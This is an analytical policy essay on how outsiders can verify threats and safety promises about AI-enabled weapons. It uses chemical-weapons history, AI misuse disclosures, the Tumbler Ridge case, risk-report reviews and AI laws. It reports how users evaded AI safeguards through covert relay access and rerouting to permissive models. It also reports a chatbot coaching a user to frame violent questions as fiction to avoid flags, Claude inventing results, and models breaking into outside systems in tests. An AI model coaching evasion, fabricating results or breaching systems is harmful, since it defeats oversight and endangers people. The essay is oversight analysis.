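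On 21 August 2013 a much larger sarin attack hit Ghouta, near Damascus. The US government put the death toll at 1,429, though other estimates were lower. Obama decided to strike, but Britain's Parliament voted against joining him. He then asked Congress for approval, which it seemed unlikely to give. As an alternative to a strike, Russia proposed that Syria surrender its chemical weapons. The table compares what followed with President Trump's responses to two later attacks. The OPCW is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the inspection body for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

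| Attack | Evidence | Delay | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghouta, August 2013, sarin | US intelligence; UN inspectors confirmed sarin but had no mandate to name a culprit | 24 days to a US–Russian agreement | Disarmament under inspection; no strike | Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals; chlorine attacks began in 2014 |
| Khan Shaykhun, April 2017, sarin | US intelligence; a joint UN–OPCW body blamed the government that October | 3 days | 59 US cruise missiles fired at an airbase | Chlorine attacks continued |
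| Douma, April 2018, chlorine | US, British and French assessments; OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian air force in January 2023 | 7 days | US, British and French strikes on three sites | No later attack on this scale is known |

Critics say Obama's threat failed. Assad crossed the line, Obama did not strike, and Assad's forces went on using chemical weapons. Obama's defenders reply that the threat achieved more than a strike would have. Missiles could not have safely destroyed the stockpile, and Assad would have had little reason to give it up if he had thought an attack impossible.

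These readings depend on which aim is used to judge the threat. The threat failed to deter the Ghouta attack, but it probably helped to force a partial disarmament afterwards. The disarmament had serious gaps. The OPCW never accepted Syria's declaration of its weapons as complete, and the deal could not remove chlorine, which has too many ordinary uses for a general ban.

The later strikes are also hard to judge. The first was quick, but it did not stop the chlorine attacks. Large attacks seem to have stopped after the second, though by then Assad was winning the war and had less need of them. Both strikes came before international investigators had named a culprit. The investigators later agreed with the governments that had acted, but took about six months in one case and almost five years in the other. A government that promises to wait for an international finding may therefore have to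 wait years.

The disarmament deal would also be difficult to copy for an AI-designed weapon. Syria had tonnes of material to hand over, but a state that had designed a pathogen could surrender every sample and still keep the sequence on a memory stick.

### Espionage through Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic assessed with high confidence that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. It estimated that the model had done 80 to 90 percent of the work.

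The company's terms already prohibited this kind of hacking. The company detected the activity in mid-September, spent ten days tracing it, banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It disclosed the activity publicly about two months after detecting it.

*Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* reports that independent security researchers disputed Anthropic's account. A common complaint was that the company had published no indicators of compromise, technical traces such as server addresses that help other defenders look for the same intruder. Some critics also doubted that Claude had worked as independently as Anthropic claimed. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had sometimes exaggerated or invented its results.

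The doubts apply more to the link to the Chinese state than to the misuse itself. Anthropic's records of what its model did are good evidence of misuse, even though outsiders could not inspect them. The company did not publish its evidence for the link, so outsiders had much less basis for judging it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives outsiders more to check, including indicators for some operations. For a Russian espionage case, it also cites a July Microsoft report on the same method of attacking hotel networks. Microsoft's report makes it easier to believe that the attacks happened, but it doesn't establish who ordered them.

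The bans stopped the accounts, but Anthropic says every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, has now adopted the 2025 campaign's methods.

### Five biological cases with unproven intent

The five biological cases in Anthropic's September report all involved working scientists. The company already prohibited making pathogens more dangerous and barred users in certain countries. Most of the bans in these cases came in May 2026, about four months before the public heard of them.

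The first case began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicant wanted to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. This kind of work, called gain-of-function research, can help with vaccines, but the applicant planned to do it at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

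Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay network, and shared its findings with the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days. Within weeks, the platform's developer was building a system to send biology questions to more permissive models, and Claude wrote much of the code. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit the results. But the operator's return gave Anthropic a clearer view of the project, including evidence that it had gone beyond a funding proposal.

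Anthropic's safeguards had mixed success in the other cases. A bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but the classifiers confined the work to weak models that provided mainly clerical help. A reseller's customer used the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application in about an hour. The application concerned orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifier hardly interfered with two other researchers' work on venoms and toxins because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons.

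In both toxin cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for evading its regional restrictions, so it did not have to prove that anyone was building a weapon. In effect, it treated concealment as the violation, but a scientist who did the same work openly from a permitted country would not have broken the regional rule.

The company withheld the names of the researchers, their institutions, their countries and the precise agents. It said it was not claiming that the researchers intended harm, and that identifying them could endanger them.

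Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the report before its release, was less cautious. He called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, according to Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The published evidence does not establish that the users were state-sponsored weapons developers. A disclosure that does not name those involved protects individuals, but commentators can still turn it into a stronger accusation that no one in particular is in a position to answer.

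Press coverage also made one of the report's numbers sound worse. Scripps News described the roughly 35 research efforts that Anthropic found in 30 days as potentially concerning. All were associated with institutions in adversarial states, and Anthropic said some had notable dual-use potential, but it called most of them "ordinary civilian science."

Anthropic was more willing to name people's countries in its conventional-weapons cases, and it named several Chinese companies, including Alibaba, that it accused of copying its models. Its high confidence in those accusations partly explains the difference. Still, the company was most specific about the offence that most directly harms its business. The report also appeared while Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public, and two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over safety, according to WDBO. The timing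 is a reason to look for independent evidence, but it doesn't make the findings false.

One of the conventional-weapons cases shows how a ban can come too late. A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that worked offline without Claude.

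### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. The case is relevant because OpenAI had banned one of her accounts eight months earlier and had considered calling the police. It did not involve weapons development in the sense that most statements on AI address, though Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reports that she received advice from ChatGPT on firearm parts.

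In June 2025, OpenAI's test for reporting a user to the police was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. That month, its automated system flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to contact the police, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. British Columbia, which is suing OpenAI, alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to contact the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. OpenAI says it found no credible and imminent planning. It closed the shooter's account and did not tell the police.

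Van Rootselaar soon moved to a second account. Mother Jones reports that ChatGPT advised her to present violent questions as fiction or hypotheticals so that she would "never get flagged again". OpenAI found the second account only after the shooting, when her name became public, and then passed it to the police.

Nobody can know whether an earlier report would have prevented the attack. Castanet reports that police had already visited her home several times over mental health concerns. OpenAI has also said that too many referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a critical account by the law firm Edelson. That risk is real, but a company that bans a user without alerting anyone who could follow up loses sight of the danger itself.

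O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that the company had loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police several months earlier, so that a user no longer had to mention a target, method or date. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new rules. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. OpenAI published the new criteria in April.

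O'Leary's letter does not mention any review of older bans after the criteria changed. A company that lowers its threshold for calling the police should recheck its recent cases, because some of them may now qualify.

Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in that quarter. The company gave no earlier figure for comparison, so it is unclear whether referrals have increased. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027.

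OpenAI has promised to notify the police, but in November it asked a US judge to dismiss 41 lawsuits over the shooting, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police, as Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports. A company can volunteer to do more than the law requires, but if OpenAI is right about the law, it could withdraw the promise. CIPPIC, a Canadian policy clinic, argues that restricting access to chatbots would not settle what companies must do when their systems detect alarming behaviour.

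OpenAI handled the explanation badly. It went to court to challenge an order from British Columbia's privacy office for documents about the case, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). It also asked the American court to keep the chat logs sealed, partly because of the police investigation. On 3 December the judge ordered their release, noting that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, as CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports. She allowed narrow redactions, including of tactical advice on making explosives and other weapons. A company explaining its own decisions could likewise publish what it knew and when, leaving out anything that would help another attacker.

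### What OpenAI did about Astra

OpenAI had promised to halt further development of a model that reached the Critical level. In early August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level for cybersecurity.

OpenAI then paused, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. It formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it to selected customers two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

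To its credit, OpenAI acted on suspicion, weeks before it confirmed that Astra met the definition, and accepted a delay to its own work. But the pauses covered only part of its development, and the largest training run resumed four days before the formal designation. Because there was no published standard for ending a halt, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had met a demanding test or had just decided it was ready. The promise would also have been easier to judge if it had specified which work would stop.

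### Whether backing down damages credibility

Leaders sometimes carry out threats they would rather drop, because they fear that nobody will believe the next one. Obama's critics argued that his retreat over Syria weakened his later threats, and some blamed the retreat for Russia's seizure of Crimea six months later. Political scientists disagree about whether rivals judge a leader's threats by whether earlier ones were carried out.

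Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), a study of crises before the First World War, argues that a reputation for weakness is harder to acquire than leaders fear. On his account, people attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they welcome to circumstances. An adversary welcomes a retreat, so it tends to assume that the other side had no good options that time. An ally that wanted firmness is more likely to conclude that the state that retreated is weak.

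In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press similarly finds that leaders in a crisis judge an adversary's threat mainly by the adversary's current power and interests. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly let his ultimatums over Berlin lapse between 1958 and 1961, yet American and British officials kept taking Soviet threats seriously as Soviet military power grew. Press would attribute Crimea to Russia caring far more about Ukraine than the United States did.

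Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo challenge this view in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). Using statistics on many disputes, they find that countries that have backed down are more likely to face new challenges. They also argue that case studies of crises can miss the effect of reputation. Rivals may choose whom to challenge partly on the basis of past behaviour, so reputation has an effect before a crisis starts and officials begin writing memos. The statistics are also limited, because something the data do not capture, such as a country's weakness, may lead it both to back down and to attract challenges.

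The evidence is too mixed to justify carrying out a bad threat just to protect a reputation. But past conduct may matter more for AI-enabled weapons than in the crises Press studied, because a correct public attribution is evidence of a government's hidden abilities as well as its will.

Attackers can also easily test AI companies' enforcement by opening an account and seeing how long it lasts. One Anthropic study draws on 832 accounts that the company banned for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026. Would-be attackers can learn from such figures that the company enforces its rules. But the operator of the chikungunya platform learned that a ban may last only a few days.

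A simulation with language models offers weak additional evidence. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model publicly signalled its intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could differ. The models compared each rival's signals with its actions. One wrote that a rival's mismatches suggested "either deliberate deception or poor impulse control" and that it should assume deception.

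In the games, threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and conflict accelerated when both sides found each other credible. If people behaved the same way, a record of carrying out threats would make a speaker more believable but would not necessarily make an opponent back down.

There are good reasons not to assume that they would. The instructions required the models to assess their rivals' credibility, and the game's memory preserved major betrayals while other events faded, so some of the attention to broken promises came from the design. The models may also have been repeating ideas from books on strategy in their training data. Payne cites an earlier study in which language models behaved significantly more aggressively than human national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

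## How outsiders can test the statement

A speaker's record makes a statement more credible only to people who can see that record. Outsiders can judge whether the policy is clear from the text alone. Checking whether the capability behind it exists usually requires someone to be given inside access, and checking whether the speaker kept the promise requires a real case and reliable records of it.

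Outsiders may be unable to verify even a clear statement. China's no-first-use pledge, for example, is one of the clearest statements any nuclear power has made, but outsiders cannot confirm that China's military plans match it.

### Who can look, and at what

| Who | What they can obtain | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Secret briefings, budgets, sworn testimony | Little time or expertise; cannot repeat what they heard |
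| Regulators | Documents and incident reports that the law requires | No power beyond the law's scope |
| Courts | Internal messages and logs | Somebody has to sue first, often after the harm |
| Auditors and invited reviewers | Unredacted reports, answers from staff | The speaker often sets the terms |
| Allies | Shared intelligence, joint exercises | They keep the secrets and have interests of their own |
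| Journalists | Leaks, former officials, court files | Partial evidence |
| Researchers | Public texts, tests of the product | No internal records |

Legislators have the widest access to a government's secrets, but they don't always use it. Before Congress voted on the Iraq war in 2002, members could read a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators had read past its five-page summary.

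Legislators who only write letters have less leverage over a company than a committee with subpoena power, which could demand an answer. After Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, Rep. Casar's office sent Anthropic a follow-up letter asking again whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, and who was responsible for checking the logs. Anthropic's reply to the first letter had not addressed that question.

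Courts can compel disclosure, as one did with the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations, but that order came months after the killings. Researchers can sometimes test a safeguard without access to secret information. In 2023 an MIT team, with the FBI's knowledge, placed test orders for DNA fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. The result is now old, but outsiders learned more about screening from it than from the suppliers' policies.

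Allies can vouch for evidence that they are not allowed to publish. Britain shared intelligence with its allies after the Salisbury poisoning, and some of them then expelled Russian diplomats despite the risk of retaliation.

Most employees do not write their company's promises, so they are partly outsiders too. At Anthropic, all full-time staff can read the unredacted *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which lists the company's safety goals. The company also has an anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Employees may well notice a broken promise first, but the public sees an internal report only if the company or the employee publishes it.

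### The secrecy problem

Anthropic says it redacts its roadmap to protect intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. The second reason is a real concern, because a government that publishes which pathogens its laboratories can trace also reveals which ones they can't. But if every speaker keeps such details secret, outsiders can't tell a bluff from a genuine threat, and they may not believe a government that does have the capability.

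Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a government can trace an engineered pathogen, and the government then announces that it can. A government without the ability could make the same announcement, so the listener has no reason to change that estimate.

Suppose a reviewer inspects the laboratories in secret and publishes only a verdict. As an illustration, take a listener who initially sees a 50 percent chance that a claimed capability is real. If the reviewer would approve 90 percent of real capabilities and 20 percent of false ones, an approval raises the listener's estimate to 82 percent. If the reviewer would approve 95 percent of real capabilities and 80 percent of false ones, the estimate rises only to 54 percent. The reviewer's access therefore does little to inform the public unless the reviewer is also willing to give a bad verdict.

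In a closed briefing, legislators can see the classified evidence, but the public sees only whether the legislators seem satisfied, and members of the governing party may seem satisfied whatever they saw. A briefing is more convincing when opposition members attend, bring technical staff and can publish a dissent without revealing classified information.

Aggregate enforcement figures reveal less to attackers, but they are easy to misread. OpenAI's 200 police referrals in a quarter, or the 35 research efforts that Anthropic found in 30 days, could rise because misuse has increased, detection has improved or the company has loosened its test. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", so readers cannot tell how many cases reached the police or any other agency. Without explaining how to evade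 its classifier, a company could publish the number of accounts flagged, reviewed, banned and referred, the usual delay at each stage, and the number of banned users it caught coming back.

### Reviews of unredacted reports

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that explain why it considers the danger from its models acceptable. Some passages are sensitive because they contain evidence that a reviewer would need but an attacker could also use. For example, the contents list of the February 2026 report includes a heading on the availability of "highly effective universal jailbreaks", meaning ones that work for many different questions, and what the company has done about them.

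SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of that report, which concerned Claude Opus 4.6. Its author, Andrew Liu, called the review "the first of its kind", according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*. SecureBio describes a form of assessment in which outsiders see the non-public data behind a company's conclusion and get answers to follow-up questions. Reviewers with that access can check whether the redacted passages support the public claim and publish a verdict without revealing those passages.

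A reviewer who reads the company's case has not rerun its experiments or watched its safeguards at work, and depends on the company to hand over the evidence that weakens the case. The verdict also applies only to the models the report covers. Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risk for its later model Claude Mythos 5.1, although the company's conclusion about that risk relied heavily on the judgement of a small number of experts. Only three of them gave feedback on chemical weapons.

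METR reviewed a different section of the February report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic gave METR additional non-public material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR (2026) then published an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, with an appendix on how the two versions differ. METR's criticism shows that a reviewer given access by the company was willing to disagree with it in public, which makes a favourable verdict from such a reviewer more credible. It doesn't show that the models were dangerous, since a badly supported conclusion can still be true.

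A reviewer of a written report cannot find a fault that the company has missed. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons filters had been off for eleven months in contractors' conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic admitted that, before April, a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

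Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' messages, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's teams produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to misuse the model. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The result is reassuring, but it depends on an Anthropic model to spot the dangerous conversations and on Anthropic staff to judge them. An outside team could have read a random sample of the conversations that Claude Sonnet 5 did not flag.

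### What exercises reveal

An exercise can show whether officials know what to do, which is hard to learn from documents. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises that RAND ran with 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases an AI-generated virus and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

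Participants named better biological monitoring and early warning as the most urgent need. They also wanted ways to track the spread of such weapons, and stronger intelligence and counterintelligence. Their recommendations consistently depended on a few judgements, such as whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, whether to restrict models or concentrate on dangerous people, and where to set the thresholds for escalation and deterrence. A government should settle where a threshold lies before declaring it publicly, because officials will have little time to do so during a pandemic.

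RAND's exercises measure what experienced people think is missing rather than how laboratories and agencies perform. The scenario also begins with an accident, so it tests detection and response better than it tests a threat to punish an attacker.

Exercises help outsiders only if someone publishes the results. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, a simulated influenza pandemic that exposed supply shortages and confusion over which agency was in charge. The public learned of the draft findings from the New York Times in March 2020, when COVID-19 was already spreading. Publishing the findings earlier would have embarrassed the department, but Congress could have acted on them.

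A government could show how well it can attribute an attack by running a blind test. An independent body would send the government's laboratories samples of known origin, mixed with natural ones, and publish how many they identified correctly and how long they took. The methods and the particular organisms could stay secret. The score would tend to overstate performance in a real attack, since the laboratories would be working from good samples.

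### Laws that make promises checkable

Several laws now require AI developers to publish or submit information they could previously withhold. The table lists the main duties of the largest developers.

| Law | Main duties | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
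| New York RAISE Act | Similar framework; report incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law is the most useful for judging a public statement. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. These developers must comply with their own published frameworks and may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If a developer redacts its framework, it must explain what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The law also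 protects employees who report serious dangers.

The law has several weaknesses. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalties, and $1 million is a small sum for a company that earns billions. The law does not require an outside audit. It deals mainly with risks from models, so a promise to call the police about a particular user may fall outside it. A developer's best-known promises may not be in the document it wrote to comply with the law. OpenAI has both a Preparedness Framework and a Frontier Governance Framework, and Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California. Someone who finds a promise in one document should check whether it appears in the other.

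The EU can impose much larger fines. A fine of 3 percent of turnover would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. The EU's code of practice, which most large Western developers have signed, also calls for outside evaluators in many cases. But much of the paperwork goes to the AI Office rather than the public, so outsiders have to trust the regulator to read it.

Anyone relying on Illinois's own measure, SB 315, should check its current text and status. The other state laws need the same check, because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state regulation of AI.

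Some proposals go further. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want US federal law to require biosecurity tests before release, monitoring for misuse afterwards and incident reports. They would also offer tax credits and some protection from lawsuits to companies that undergo independent audits. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that governments require developers to test their most capable models, bring in external evaluators and disclose the results.

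### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary two-page document. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The companies agreed to four layers of checks. They will monitor what their models can do in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. An internal team will check that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator will assess them independently, and a committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure any problems are fixed.

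The promise of an outside auditor goes beyond what California requires, and it covers companies that had previously said less about audits. But Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company can therefore hire its own auditor and agree on its own test. The auditor's findings go to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish them.

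An outsider will find it hard to tell whether a signatory has kept its word. The signatories could help by naming their auditors, describing the access those auditors had and publishing at least a summary verdict. The accord says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but for now it carries no penalty for a company that breaks it. A company that falsely claimed to have passed an audit might still break California's rule on misleading statements.

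### When the speaker rewrites the promise

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the company's pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic would no longer pause on those grounds if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It replaced the pledge with regular Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

The company's main reason for adding the condition was that careful developers should not pause alone. Its defenders can add that an honest, weaker promise is better than a strong one the company would not have kept, because governments might have relied on a pause that would not have happened. Critics reply that a pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close behind. A company that is far ahead has little to lose by pausing, even without a pledge, so in their view the new condition removes the promise when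 commercial pressure is strongest.

An outsider can judge a revision like this by finding a case where the old and new texts lead to different actions. If a model lacked adequate safeguards and a rival was close behind, the old text would require a pause but the new one would not. The promise is clearly weaker on that point, even if other parts of the text improved.

Anthropic made the change in the same month that it admitted how subjective its assessments of Claude Opus 4.6 had become. The timing alone can't show whether the company was escaping a rule that was about to become burdensome or had found the rule unworkable, because it is consistent with both.

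The replacement should be tested separately. The Risk Reports have produced some openness, including METR's criticism and the disclosure about contractors. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewer, according to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026). But the blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August report. That report includes a section in which Claude reviews one of the risk assessments, but a review by a company's own model is no substitute for an outside review.

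Later revisions can also change the thresholds. The contents list of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons. Someone comparing it with the February report has to check whether a difference in findings comes from a change in the model or in how the thresholds are defined.

California's law helps outsiders a little. A large developer that materially changes the framework it published under the law must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer must follow its current framework, but the law does not stop it from adopting a weaker one.

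### Scoring two statements

An outsider can give a statement a score from 0 to 2 on each of the three questions.

| Score | Is the policy clear? | Does the capability exist? | Was the promise kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A reader could tell when the act had occurred and whether the response had followed | Outsiders with access have tested every essential part | Outsiders have confirmed it |
| 1 | A reader could tell only one of these | Outsiders have confirmed some parts | The record is mixed, or rests on the speaker's word |
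| 0 | A reader could tell neither | There is no outside evidence, or an essential part is missing | The speaker failed to act in a known case |

If no case has come up, the last score should be "untested". The scores should not be added together, because a clear but empty threat would still get a fairly high total. The lowest score shows what outsiders should question the speaker about.

The *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* claims that the United States can identify aggressors and hold them accountable. A foreign state's secret release of an AI-designed virus would test that claim. Among AI developers, for example, Anthropic has promised to "maintain or improve on" its current protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons.

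| Question | US claim, for a covert biological attack | Anthropic's promise on protections |
|---|---|---|
| Clear? | 1: such an attack is plainly aggression, but "accountable" could mean anything | 1: the duty is clear, but the text gives no measure of how strong the protections are |
| Capable? | 0: the Belfer inventory finds essential parts of attribution missing | 1: SecureBio examined the company's case, but the filters did not cover contractors for months |
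| Kept? | Untested | 1: most of the evidence comes from Anthropic |

Someone could reasonably argue that a score should be one point higher or lower. The American claim might deserve a higher score for a missile attack, where the attacker is much easier to identify. Rewriting the claim would make it clearer, and CGSR reports renewed interest within the Pentagon in fitting deterrence strategy to the features of biological threats. But the capability score would stay at 0 until the missing parts of attribution exist and someone outside the responsible agencies has tested them.

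Anthropic could raise its scores more quickly because it controls the service. It could let an outside team send test requests through every route into its models, including the one contractors use, without warning the staff who run the filters. If the team published the share of requests that got through and repeated the test after each major release, outsiders could see whether the protections had held.
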